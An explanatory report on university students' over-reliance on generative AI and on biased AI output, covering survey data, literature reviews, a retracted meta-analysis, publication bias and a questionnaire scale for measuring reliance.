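# Over-reliance and Biased Output in University Use of Generative AI: What Research Reports and How It Is Measured

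## Generative AI at university and the two problems defined

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code in response to a request. University students use it to explain concepts, summarise readings, debug programs and draft essays. Many lecturers use it to prepare assignments and notes, and fewer use it to write feedback. Two problems recur in research on this use. One is over-reliance, in which students accept output they should have questioned or hand over thinking that a task is meant to train. The other is bias, in which the output treats groups of people, varieties of language or points of view unequally. The two have to be defined separately to be measured, because a student can rely too heavily on fair output, and a careful student can still get worse feedback than a classmate because of a name.

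### How a language model produces text

Text-generating tools run on a large language model (LLM). Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) lists textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites among the sources of this writing. Further training, known as tuning, makes some kinds of answer more likely than others, largely based on ratings that people or other models give to sample answers. When a student types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.

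No step in that cycle checks whether a statement is true. Many tools now also search the web, which gives the model better material, but the model still generates its answer token by token. A model trained on thousands of bibliographies can therefore produce a reference with a believable author, journal and year whether or not the article exists. Because the same procedure produces true and false references, both read equally smoothly.

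Bias enters a model's output in several ways. The training text contains more from some countries, languages and opinions than from others, and it contains old stereotypes. Tuning adds the preferences of the raters and of the company that instructed them. The wording of the request and details about the person also matter. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which first-person requests drew more emotional or biased answers than third-person ones, and another study in which requests with male-associated names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent requests with female-associated names. Developers have since replaced most of the models behind such findings, so the findings are a safer guide to how bias arises than to the size of any effect.

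### How many students use it

The best-known figures come from the UK, where the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, publishes an annual student poll sponsored by Kortext, a supplier of digital textbooks and study tools. Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, reported that the share of undergraduates using any AI tool had risen from 66% to 92% in a year. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, reported a figure of 95% and found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 53% in the 2024 survey. The polling company Savanta surveyed 1,041 full-time undergraduates in December 2024 for the 2025 edition and 1,054 in December 2025 for the 2026 edition, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

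These numbers are less reliable than they look. The tools counted in the 95% include Grammarly, Google Translate and automatic YouTube captions as well as ChatGPT, and the most common single answer, generating text, was only 56%, down from 64% a year earlier. The question about assessed work covered anything a student had ever done, so one request for an explanation is enough to count. Some 61% had used AI to explain a concept and 49% to summarise an article, while 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work. That last figure, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, is probably the trend to watch. A different organisation, the admissions service UCAS, ran the 2024 poll, and HEPI has since added answer options, so some of the jump between 2024 and 2025 may come from changes in method.

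Still, nobody seriously doubts that nearly all students now use these tools. Hossain and Nawmi (2026) point out in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* that dividing students into users and non-users is therefore no longer a useful measure. A student who checks and rewrites the AI's output and one who pastes it in unread both count as users.

The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 659 undergraduates in November 2025. Of the 592 who answered the question on frequency, 46% said they used LLMs every day, and around 30% a few times a week. When asked about over-reliance, 90% were somewhat or very concerned, and about two-thirds chose "very". MIT (2026) cites these results in the report of its committee on AI in teaching. The respondents were volunteers and made up 14.5% of the undergraduate body. Their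 mix of subjects matched enrolment, but students with strong feelings about AI may still have been more likely to answer. The answers on concern also show only that students recognise the problem, not how many of them over-rely on AI.

British students seem to be getting less wary. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share who said that false results made them less likely to use AI fell from 51% to 35%, and the share who said the same of biased results fell from 37% to 32%. The tools may have made fewer mistakes, or students may have stopped looking for them, but which of these happened cannot be determined from a poll.

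### Over-reliance as accepting wrong output

The older meaning of over-reliance comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined *misuse* of automation as overreliance on it, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or make skewed decisions. They defined *disuse* as neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

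Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, and much of the research on students depends on this distinction. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the agent provides. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A student may trust a chatbot but not use it because the course bans it, while another distrusts it and copies from it anyway. Inferring either student's reliance from a questionnaire about trust will therefore give the wrong result. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is *overtrust*, which is a likely cause of over-reliance but must be measured separately.

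Researchers applied this idea to AI in experiments where people receive advice on questions with known answers. Participants over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. Later researchers built formulas on these definitions. One tendency that contributes to errors in reliance is *automation bias*, which ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* describes as favouring an automated suggestion over contrary information from other sources, including one's own judgement. The term refers to a habit of the user, not to bias in the AI's output.

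*Preparing Students for AI-Powered Materials Discovery* (2026) summarises experiments by Shaw and Nave in which AI help raised accuracy when the AI was correct and lowered it when the AI was faulty. AI help could also inflate people's confidence, even after errors. This inflated confidence is troubling for a university because a student who feels sure has little reason to go back and check.

Student writing fits this scheme badly, though. Hossain and Nawmi observe that an essay offers no single recommendation to accept or reject, and no answer key for scoring the choice. A student may take a sentence from the AI, drop a paragraph, ask for a new outline and rewrite the ending. A marker can identify a false date in the result, but it is much harder to judge whether the student was wrong to adopt a competent but dull line of argument.

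### Over-reliance as skipped effort

Education researchers often use "over-reliance" in a different sense, which starts from the idea of *cognitive offloading*. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind, so as to reduce mental work. Tilting one's head to read a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder are both harmless examples. Offloading becomes a problem when students pass to a device the work they would have learned from.

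A second-year biology student is asked to calculate a confidence interval, the range of plausible values for an average, from 100 leaf measurements for a weekly exercise. The student pastes the exercise into a chatbot, copies out the correct interval and working, and gets full marks. By the standard of the automation researchers, this is appropriate reliance because the AI was right and the student followed it. But the department set the exercise so that students would learn to calculate an interval, and this student practised none of the steps. In the education sense, this is over-reliance, and it would be even if the AI never made an error. More accurate models reduce the number of wrong answers that students accept, but they don't stop students from skipping the effort and may well make skipping it more tempting.

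In *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, which is mainly about schools, Lodge and Loble (2026) try to distinguish harmless from harmful offloading. They argue that offloading helps when it removes load that is incidental to the learning, as when a history student has AI check grammar and so has more attention left for the evidence. It harms when it removes the essential work, as when the student asks for the whole essay. The principle is sound, but applying it depends on what the task is meant to teach. Lodge and Loble count asking AI for counter-arguments to one's thesis as a beneficial use, but in a course on argumentation, finding them may be the skill students are there to learn, just as grammar is for someone learning the language. A researcher therefore cannot identify over-reliance in this sense from a chat log alone, without knowing the lecturer's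 purpose in setting the task.

Researchers and educators use both meanings, often without saying which one they mean. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, describe two strands of research on learning with AI, one on whether students can judge the accuracy of output and one on whether they keep control of their own learning. University staff and students in *Methodological Variation in Studying Staff and Student Perceptions of AI* (2026) raised both kinds of complaint. Some had seen classmates put AI text into assignments without fact-checking it, and others described computing students who generated code and never compared it with an attempt of their own. The newer term "cognitive surrender" is also used in both ways. Shaw and Nave use it for accepting AI output with little scrutiny, while the MIT committee applies it to students who turn to AI as soon as a problem gets hard.

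How researchers measure over-reliance depends on which meaning they choose. They can detect uncritical acceptance with a seeded error, a mistake planted in the output to see who notices. They can detect skipped effort with a later test taken without the AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) instead looks at the work itself and estimates the fraction of mental effort that the tool took over. A study that uses one of these methods covers only one of the two meanings, even if it draws conclusions about "over-reliance" in general.

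### Generated-content bias

Generated-content bias means systematic differences or slants in AI output that disadvantage or misrepresent a group, a language variety or a viewpoint. At a university it takes four main forms. The most direct is unequal treatment of students, where the same essay receives warmer or more demanding feedback depending on the name, gender or background attached to it. The second is stereotyped portrayal, such as case studies in which the engineers are men and the nurses women, or pictures of "a scientist" who is nearly always white. The third is a preference for standard English, where a model rates or corrects writing in a dialect, or by someone working in a second language, more harshly than its content deserves. The fourth, cultural or political slant, is the hardest to identify because it has to be judged against some view of what a balanced answer would look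 like. A fairly clear case would be a reading list on world history drawn almost entirely from American and British authors.

The word "systematic" separates bias from ordinary error. Suppose an AI marks 200 essays of equal quality, half of them by second-language writers. If its marks are randomly off by up to five points in either direction, the marking is unreliable, but the two groups' averages will be about the same. If the second-language essays average three points lower, the marking is biased. Averaging over more essays reduces random error but not bias, so a single bad output almost never proves bias. An invented reference is an error, but a model that invents references far more often for African history than for European history is also biased.

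Not every difference in output counts as bias. A student who asks for help with vocabulary should get different feedback from one who does not. The definition requires a disadvantage or a misrepresentation, and showing either can require argument. For example, extra praise for one group may seem kind but still leave its members with less criticism to learn from.

Bias is also harder for an individual student to notice than error. A student can, in principle, look up a doubtful date, but one who received less warm feedback because of their name doesn't see the feedback another name would have received. Detecting the difference usually requires running the same request many times with different names and comparing the results.

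### Why people rely too much

The most obvious reason is that AI saves effort. In the 2026 HEPI survey, 45% of students said that saving time made them more likely to use AI, and 47% said the same of improving the quality of their work. Checking an answer uses up some of the time saved. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reviews experimental work suggesting that people take this into account and decide strategically whether to verify, and that task difficulty affects how much they over-rely. Students told the MIT committee that they were most tempted when they feared missing a deadline.

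Fluent answers make the problem worse. Lodge and Loble argue that readers mistake the ease of following a well-written answer for understanding the subject. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026) notes that students also tend to take the strain of hard study as a sign that they are learning badly, and so prefer easier activities. In an example from Stephenson and Armstrong's report that fits this account, medical students worked through virtual patient cases under four teaching arrangements. Those who had a diagnostic AI tool but no feedback scored lowest and felt the most confident.

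Students may also over-rely on generative AI because they lack the knowledge to check it. Spotting a flaw in an explanation of inflation takes some knowledge of economics, and first-year students use the tool because they don't have that knowledge yet. This argument is persuasive, but it may not apply to copying, since students who know enough to check an answer may still not do so. Jin and colleagues analysed the chat and code-editing logs of 79 college students in a web programming course. In the most passive pattern, which made up 44% of the exchanges they classified, students asked for generic help or a direct answer and then took the response as given. The patterns looked much the same whether or not students had already mastered the material.

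The same literature lists other problems that overlap with these two. Models fabricate facts and sources, and over-reliant students accept these errors. Cheating means breaking a course's rules, but a student can over-rely on AI without breaking any. Students compromise privacy when they paste personal or confidential material into commercial services, which often record sessions for training by default. Access is unequal because many students cannot afford the top subscriptions, which cost as much as $200 a month in June 2026, according to the MIT committee.

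### Reading an effect size

Studies of both problems report results on all sorts of scales: exam marks, essay grades, counts of errors found. To compare them, researchers convert differences into an *effect size*, which in its most common form is

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose students who practised without AI average 65 on an exam, students who practised with it average 60, and the SD is 10. The effect size is the gap divided by the SD, 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5 SD. A one-point gap on a 20-point quiz with an SD of 2 gives the same effect size. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the better group would score higher than about 69% of the other group.

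The effect size depends as much on the spread of marks as on the gap. In a selective course where marks cluster tightly, with an SD of 5, the same five-point difference is 1.0 SD, although no student has gained or lost an extra mark. The effect size also does not measure certainty. An effect of 0.5 SD could easily be luck with 30 students but almost certainly is not with 3,000.

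## What the literature reviews report and how to weigh them

Readers who want to know how serious over-reliance and bias are will probably start with a literature review, since one review can summarise dozens of studies. Many are available. Zhang, Deng and Ge, writing in the *Journal of Educational Computing Research*, analysed 35 existing reviews of generative AI in education. Most such reviews list challenges, and nearly all of these lists include over-reliance and bias. A problem may be listed because researchers measured it or only because many of them mentioned it, and it can take some work to find out which.

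### How researchers make a systematic review

Systematic reviewers report their search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat the work. Many follow PRISMA, a reporting checklist with a flow chart that shows how many papers the reviewers discarded at each step. For example, Gabay, Funa and Ricafort (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Academic Writing in Higher Education*, searched Google Scholar, Scopus and other databases for studies published from 2024 to mid-2025 and found 1,599 records. They removed 1,334 before screening and rejected 180 of the other 265 after reading their titles and abstracts. That left 85 papers to read in full, of which they kept 25.

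The reviewers then code the papers by labeling the passages that bear on their questions and grouping the labels into themes. Coding discards a lot of information. A passage about students who stop thinking for themselves can get the label "over-reliance" whether it reports a test result or a worry that the researchers added in their last paragraph.

Careful reviewers have a second person code some of the papers as a check. An, Koh and Liu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in higher education*, did this for nine of their 39 articles. For learning outcomes, they report a kappa of 0.826 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The two coders therefore read the articles in much the same way, but their agreement is not evidence that the articles were right.

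Some reviewers also grade the quality of each study. Gabay and colleagues did not, which is normal for a scoping review. The aim of such a review is to map the existing research, so a course with six students in Denmark and a survey of 2,555 students at a British university each count as one study. Gabay and colleagues call the evidence "largely descriptive".

### Why the same two problems keep appearing

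The search terms partly explain these findings. Idris and Nasir (2026), in *A Systematic Review of the Risk and Concern of Generative AI Integration*, searched for papers containing the words "generative", "AI", "effects", "risk" and "education". Papers found with the word "risk" will naturally discuss risks. A 2024 review of over-reliance on chatbots went further, with search terms that included "biases", "plagiarism", "privacy concerns" and "critical thinking". It then listed algorithmic bias, plagiarism and privacy among the five ethical issues it identified.

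Researchers who write about AI in teaching usually include some cautions, whatever their data cover, and reviewers can code those cautions as findings. Reviews also share sources. The reviews by Gabay and colleagues and by Idris and Nasir both include a survey by Yusuf and colleagues of 1,217 students and lecturers, so two reviews that agree do not necessarily confirm a finding independently.

The problems may still be real, but the number of reviews that name a problem shows how much researchers discuss it, and is a poor guide to how common or harmful it is.

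### What the reviews found

The 2024 review is the one most directly about over-reliance. From 14 studies, the reviewers concluded that heavy dependence on chatbots can weaken critical thinking, decision-making and analytical thinking. Several of the studies were very small, including one with 16 college students and another with 15 learners of English, and others were not about reliance. In their introduction, the reviewers cite Gao and colleagues for a trend of users accepting chatbot output without checking it. By the reviewers' own later summary, however, Gao and colleagues tested whether judges could tell scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT from real ones, a task that did not involve relying on a chatbot. The judges recognised 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine ones.

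The reviewers also count ten studies that identified algorithmic bias. Most of their examples are statements about training data, such as the warning that a model trained on one group's essays could mark other groups' essays unfairly. Such a warning is a hypothesis until someone tests it on actual essays.

An and colleagues' review is more useful because it separates what students learned from what they thought they had learned. They searched ten databases in June 2024, found 1,987 records and kept 39 empirical articles, nearly 90% of them on undergraduates. All but one of the articles reported students' opinions of how well the AI had helped them. Only 16 reported learning as measured by tests, quizzes or marked assignments. Of those, 15 found an improvement and one found no significant difference.

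This result is weaker evidence in favour of AI than it looks. Twenty-four of the 39 studies had fewer than 50 participants, and in most, researchers did not assign students at random. Students tend to know more after a month of any course, so a gain is little evidence that AI helped unless researchers compare it with the gain in a similar group that didn't use it. Marked assignments are a doubtful measure of learning if students could use the AI while writing them. An and colleagues also included only studies in which a teacher or researcher directed the use of AI. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes students who turn to a chatbot on their own initiative the night before a deadline, and over-reliance is probably most common among such students.

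Opinions varied with the type of use. For each type, An and colleagues divided the number of reported challenges by the number of reported successes. The ratio was 0.729, or about 73 challenges per 100 successes, when students had AI create content for them, and 0.105 when they used it to plan, monitor and evaluate their own studying. The ratios for translating, refining text, finding information, getting feedback and conversation fell between the two. The abstract wrongly says that these five uses had higher ratios than content creation, so it helps to check the body of a review before quoting its summary. The ratios fit the idea that handing over the work is riskier than getting help with it. But they are based on counts of coded remarks, so a mild complaint about repetitive answers counts as much as a report that a student learned nothing.

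Coman, Gherheș and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating opportunities and challenges of generative AI in higher education*, started from 46 documents in the Web of Science database and analysed 27 peer-reviewed articles in depth. In their abstract, they list academic integrity, data privacy, equity and responsible governance as persistent issues. The list does not include over-reliance by that name, and it includes bias only to the extent that "equity" covers it. Reviewers choose their own categories, so a team that cares about governance will sort the same literature differently from one that cares about cognition.

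Idris and Nasir, of Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia, sorted their material into ethical integrity, academic integrity, cognitive risk and technical risk. They put bias among the ethical problems and over-reliance among the cognitive ones. One database returned 1,902 hits, too many to manage, so they kept only publications from 2024 onwards. The search then produced 543 records. They screened these down to 56, then dropped three duplicates and 31 ineligible papers. That leaves 22, but their table of selected studies lists only 20. The gap may be a simple mistake, but if two studies are missing from the table, readers cannot check them. The 20 listed studies also cover people other than university students, including mathematics teachers and children in Taiwan.

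Zhang and colleagues found similar problems across the 35 reviews they examined. Reviewers differed in which databases they searched, how openly they described the search, and whether they appraised the quality of the studies. Few offered concrete strategies for reducing bias, over-reliance or other risks. This may be because the underlying studies mostly mention the risks without testing ways to reduce them.

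### Mentioned, perceived or measured

The remedy for a vague list is to follow the citation behind each item and find out what the cited researchers did. There are roughly three possibilities:

- **Mentioned.** The researchers raise the problem in their introduction, discussion or recommendations, and have no data on it.
- **Perceived.** They asked students or staff whether the problem worries them or whether they have noticed it.
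- **Measured.** They observed the problem itself against some standard, for example by checking whether students accepted an answer known to be wrong, or by comparing the feedback that a model gave to different groups.

*A study on AI-enabled course development, AI proficiency, and first-year students' academic and psychological adjustment* reports that 73.5% of students worried that over-reliance on AI would hinder independent thinking, while 83.48% believed that AI improves learning efficiency. Both figures are real data about students' perceptions, but neither measures AI's effect on their thinking or efficiency. A reviewer who cites the first as evidence that AI hinders independent thinking could equally cite the second as evidence that AI improves learning.

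Students' perceptions are probably an even worse guide to bias than to over-reliance. In a study included in the 2024 review, Malik and colleagues surveyed 245 undergraduates in Indonesia. About 75% were concerned about reduced critical thinking, and only 40% about algorithmic bias. Bias is harder for students to notice, so the lower figure doesn't show that it is the smaller problem.

Even a precise figure in a review may not measure the problem it describes. The 2024 review reports that over-reliance made 68.9% of students lazier in a survey of 285 students in Pakistan and China. But the survey team used partial least squares, which estimates how strongly answers to one set of questions are associated with answers to another, not how many students became lazier. The most likely explanation is that someone misreported a coefficient of 0.689 as a percentage of students.

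### Tracing a claim about over-reliance

Idris and Nasir write that studies "have demonstrated" that dependency on generative AI undermines students' autonomy and reduces independent thinking and problem-solving. They cite Wang and Li's *The Impact of AI Usage on University Students’ Willingness for Autonomous Learning* (2024), whose title seems to fit the claim.

Wang and Li ran an online survey of students at Chinese universities in May and June 2024 and got 721 valid responses. On a five-point scale, the students rated 27 statements about how useful and satisfying they found generative AI, how confident they were with it, how they felt while using it, whether they intended to keep using it, and how willing they were to learn autonomously. The survey did not measure dependence, independent thinking or problem-solving.

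The main result on autonomy is even in the opposite direction. Students who more strongly intended to keep using AI were more willing to learn autonomously, with a path coefficient of 0.314. (A path coefficient shows how strongly two measures are related after the model accounts for its other links.) But this isn't evidence that AI builds autonomy. One of the four statements used to measure autonomous learning was "I am willing to use generative AI for autonomous learning", and the other three were about changes after using AI tools. People who like a tool and plan to keep using it will tend to agree with all four. Wang and Li also note that a survey taken at a single point in time cannot establish cause and effect.

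Over-reliance does come up in the article. In their recommendations, Wang and Li advise universities to help students understand its potential negative effects, such as losing control over the technology. So the correct label is "mentioned". Idris and Nasir nevertheless return to the same article in their conclusion, for the claim that over-reliance hinders the *long-term* development of problem-solving, which a single questionnaire could not have shown even with the right questions in it. Their own table contains a more promising source, a study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues entitled *Do you have AI dependency?*

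The claim may still be true. What the trace establishes is that this citation gives no reason to believe it.

### Tracing a claim about bias

Idris and Nasir refer to "documented cases of gender bias and racial profiling" in the output of generative AI. They cite *Creative Use of OpenAI in Education* (French, Levi and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a games programming course at London Metropolitan University. Eight students on the course investigated what ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 could do for game developers.

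The relevant passage describes a class demonstration from November 2022, in which the lecturers shared pictures DALL-E 2 had produced for two requests to show students its limits. The first request was for a photograph of a nutritious English meal on a white tablecloth, and French and colleagues took the results as a sign of cultural stereotyping. The second, for an AI developer sitting on the moon with a pizza and a computer, produced an odd selection of humans and one green alien, all eating pepperoni, who looked nothing like the diverse class of twenty.

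The demonstration seems to have worked well as teaching, but it is very weak evidence of bias. French and colleagues did not count the men and women in the pictures, repeat the requests many times, or compare the results with a benchmark such as the actual make-up of the profession. They did not report finding gender bias, and nothing in the demonstration amounts to racial profiling, which means treating people as suspects because of their race. They also say that the cohort was too small for definite conclusions.

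This claim is harder to label than the one about over-reliance, because French and colleagues did look at some output. "Mentioned, with an illustration" is about right. For the label to be "measured", they would have needed a few hundred pictures from the same request and a rule, chosen beforehand, for what counts as misrepresentation. Even then, the result would describe only DALL-E 2 as it was in late 2022.

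Each of these traces takes perhaps half an hour. Nobody can do that for every item in a long review, but it is worth doing for any claim a university intends to act on.

### Pooled numbers and a retraction

Some reviewers go beyond themes and calculate an average effect in a *meta-analysis*. They convert each study's result to an effect size and average these, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average is often reported as *g*, which expresses the effect in standard deviations with a small correction for small samples. A single number from dozens of studies is easy to quote, but it is subject to all the weaknesses of those studies.

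The best-known review in this field, Wang and Fan (2025), was retracted by its journal on 22 April 2026, after Ingebrigtsen and Lukic published a critique of its analysis. The review pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT in education and reported an effect of g = 0.867 on learning performance. If that figure were accurate and scores were normally distributed, the average student with ChatGPT would have outperformed about 81% of the students without it. Very few changes in teaching have an effect that large, so there was reason to doubt the result from the start.

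Because the article has been retracted, nobody should now cite 0.867 as evidence that ChatGPT improves learning. The retraction does not apply to the 51 studies, some of which may be sound, and it does not show that the effect is zero. The figure still appears in reviews, policy papers and slides from before April 2026, and most of these will not be corrected. Anyone who finds a striking average in a document of that age should check the original article's page on the journal's site for a retraction notice.

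A pooled average can also mislead when the studies differ a lot. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* (2025), another meta-analysis, reports g = 1.426 where students had a teacher's support in using the AI, and g = 0.077 where they did not. The average student would therefore beat about 92% of the comparison group with a teacher's support and about 53% without it. An overall average of such results would describe neither situation. The contrast also raises the possibility that the teachers produced much of the gain.

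### What the comparison group was doing

Whether the teachers or the AI deserve the credit depends on what happened in the control group. *ChatGPT in Education* (Weidlich and colleagues, 2025) criticises the research because many studies have control groups so poor that a difference in scores cannot be attributed to ChatGPT.

If one group in a statistics course gets a chatbot, two extra hours of practice a week and instant feedback on every exercise, while the other group gets the textbook, a better exam result in the first group could be due to the chatbot, the practice or the feedback. A fair comparison would give both groups the same hours and exercises, and students without the chatbot would get feedback from a person or an ordinary program. The difference in results would probably be smaller, but it would be better evidence of the chatbot's effect.

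The outcome measure needs the same scrutiny. If students in the AI group can still use AI while writing the essay that researchers mark, the score reflects what the student and software can do together. Employers may care about that, but it is not evidence of learning. A meta-analysis that combines these scores with closed-exam results averages measures of two different things.

### Publication bias

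*Publication bias* is the tendency for studies with positive or striking results to appear in journals while others stay unpublished. It can make even a set of well-designed studies misleading. The term is unrelated to bias in AI output.

Suppose that ten teams each test a chatbot tutor on 40 students, 20 with the tutor and 20 without, and that its true benefit is 0.10 SD. In groups that small, luck has a large influence. The ten results might be:

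−0.45, −0.25, −0.10, 0.00, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70

The average of all the results is 0.10, which is correct. Suppose that any team with a result below 0.20 either doesn't write it up or can't get it published. Readers then see only the last four results, which average 0.40, four times the true value. Nobody has cheated, and a meta-analyst who pools the four published studies without error will still get 0.40. Adding more studies selected in the same way would make the estimate look more certain without bringing it closer to 0.10.

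Statisticians can look for signs of missing studies by comparing the effects reported in small and large published studies. At the usual 5% level, a difference has to reach about 0.64 SD to be statistically significant with 20 students per group, but only about 0.20 SD with 200 per group. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will therefore show much larger effects than the large ones. This pattern can also have other causes, such as more attentive teaching in a small pilot, so an average corrected for missing studies is itself an estimate and can be too high or too low.

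An and colleagues report improvements in 15 of 16 studies, a suspiciously high rate given that most of the studies were small. A trial with 20 students per group will detect a substantial true benefit of 0.5 SD only about a third of the time, so 16 such trials should yield five or six significant results. The higher count suggests that failures went unpublished, that many of the "improvements" were simple before-and-after gains with no comparison group, or both.

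Bartoš and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses across the field. Their results suggest publication bias in this literature, so the problem extends beyond one retracted article. Having 67 meta-analyses is not reassuring by itself, because meta-analyses on the same topic draw on many of the same studies. If selective publication inflated the effects reported in those studies, it also inflated every average based on them.

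The evidence here doesn't support the conclusion that AI harms learning. In the example with ten teams, the true effect is smaller than the published one but still positive. Poor comparison groups can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one, for instance when students in the "no AI" group use ChatGPT at home. The preference for striking results can also favour negative findings, since a study in which chatbots ruin students' reasoning is at least as likely to attract attention as one in which they help a little. Average marks don't measure over-reliance, because a course's average can rise while a sizeable minority of its students stop doing the work. Evidence of harm has to come from studies that measure it directly, especially with tests that students take without AI.

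## Measuring reliance with questionnaires

Questionnaires are the easiest way to study over-reliance, because a university can send twenty questions to every student without access to anyone's chats or drafts. Most published findings about students' reliance come from questionnaires. What these findings mean depends on how the questions are worded, and two questionnaires can produce almost opposite results for similar students.

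### Frequency, manner or dependence

Researchers choosing a questionnaire first need to decide whether to measure how often students use AI, how they rely on it, or whether they have become psychologically dependent on it. Frequency is the easiest to ask about, and adoption surveys such as HEPI's focus on it, but it is a poor measure of the other two. In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between 400 students' frequency of use and their scores on a dependence scale. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Squaring 0.37 gives about 0.14, so frequency accounts for only about 14% of the variation in dependence scores.

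Manner of reliance is what students do with the output, whether they check it, rewrite it, argue with it or paste it in. Dependence is a lasting disposition that may include anxiety when the tool is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down. A student can paste in every answer without feeling attached to the chatbot, or feel lost without it and still check every line.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use", their umbrella term, and found that many used "dependence", "addiction" and "over-reliance" interchangeably. They sorted the studies into three strands: compulsive use, which researchers modelled on gambling or gaming addiction; cognitive over-reliance, in which people hand over their thinking to AI; and emotional dependence, in which people become attached to the chatbot.

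The questions often did not match the type of reliance a study was about. Of seven studies framed around cognitive over-reliance, only two used items that mainly measured it. Three used items about addiction-like behaviour, and the other two used a mixture or could not be classified. One study of the companion chatbot Replika borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another treated agreement with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" as a sign of dependence, though a student might prefer ChatGPT simply because it works.

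Dagnino and colleagues argue that AI use is problematic when it produces distress, loss of control or real impairment. This standard is sensible for a counselling service, but it can miss what worries a lecturer. A student who copies a correct answer every week might feel no distress, be able to stop at any time, and show no impairment until the exam. For most teaching purposes, it is better to measure how students rely on AI.

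### The GenAI Reliance Types Scale

Hossain and Nawmi built the GenAI Reliance Types Scale (GenAI-RTS) to measure how people rely on generative AI in academic writing. They derived four types of reliance from theories of learning and writing. *Strategic* reliance means planning how to use the AI and checking what it produces. *Instrumental* reliance means delegating limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, while doing the main thinking oneself. *Dependent* reliance means handing all the writing to the AI and accepting the result. *Dialogic* reliance means developing ideas through a back-and-forth with the AI.

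They then wrote 25 items, and three faculty experts helped them cut the list to 20. Students rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each subscale's score is the average of its four items. Strategic reliance has eight items, four on planning and four on checking.

The researchers gave the scale to 382 undergraduates at a public research university in the eastern United States, about a quarter of the students they had approached. No racial group made up a majority of the sample. They also interviewed 14 of the students, chosen to include high, medium and low scorers.

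| Subscale | Sample item | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: deliberate use | "I set clear objectives for using generative AI tools before each writing session." | 3.54 | 0.75 |
| Strategic: critical evaluation | "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources." | 5.11 | 0.85 |
| Instrumental | "I use generative AI tools to rephrase or clarify complex sentences in my drafts." | 3.92 | 0.88 |
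| Dependent | "I rarely question the accuracy or reliability of suggestions" from these tools. | 2.64 | 0.88 |
| Dialogic | "I pose follow-up questions to generative AI tools" to get fuller or subtler answers. | 4.29 | 0.86 |

**Reliability** here means internal consistency, or how closely a student's answers to the items in one subscale agree. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. All five subscales pass. Reliability also gives a margin of error for an individual score:

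standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

For the dependent subscale, the standard deviation is 1.50, so the standard error is 1.50 × √0.12, or about 0.52 points. A student who scores 3 might have a true level from about 2 to 4. That range is too wide for decisions about individuals, although an average over 200 students would be much more precise.

Items that repeat one another also make a high value easier to get. The answers within four of the five subscales agreed so closely that Hossain and Nawmi suspect some redundancy. They have not yet tested whether students would give the same answers a month later, which is a different kind of reliability.

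**Factor fit** is how well students' answers support the way the researchers grouped the items. Each group is meant to reflect a factor, an underlying tendency that leads students to answer those items alike. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the grouping explains the answers than a model in which all items are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining mismatch, so a perfect score is 0. A common minimum standard is a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08, and a stricter one is about 0.95 and 0.06.

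The four-type model fitted the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.795 and an RMSEA of 0.122. When Hossain and Nawmi split strategic reliance into planning and checking, the resulting five-factor model had a CFI of 0.916 and an RMSEA of 0.079. They had specified this model in advance as one of six to compare, so they didn't just search until something fitted. But it only narrowly meets the minimum standard, and they have tested it in just one sample. They also report a CFI of 0.976 from a second method of estimation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same method produced 0.913 for a model with only one general factor, which is plainly wrong for these data.

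Students reported much more checking than planning, and a combined "strategic" score would not show when a student plans carefully but never checks. Anyone who uses the scale should therefore report planning and checking separately, which gives five scores instead of four.

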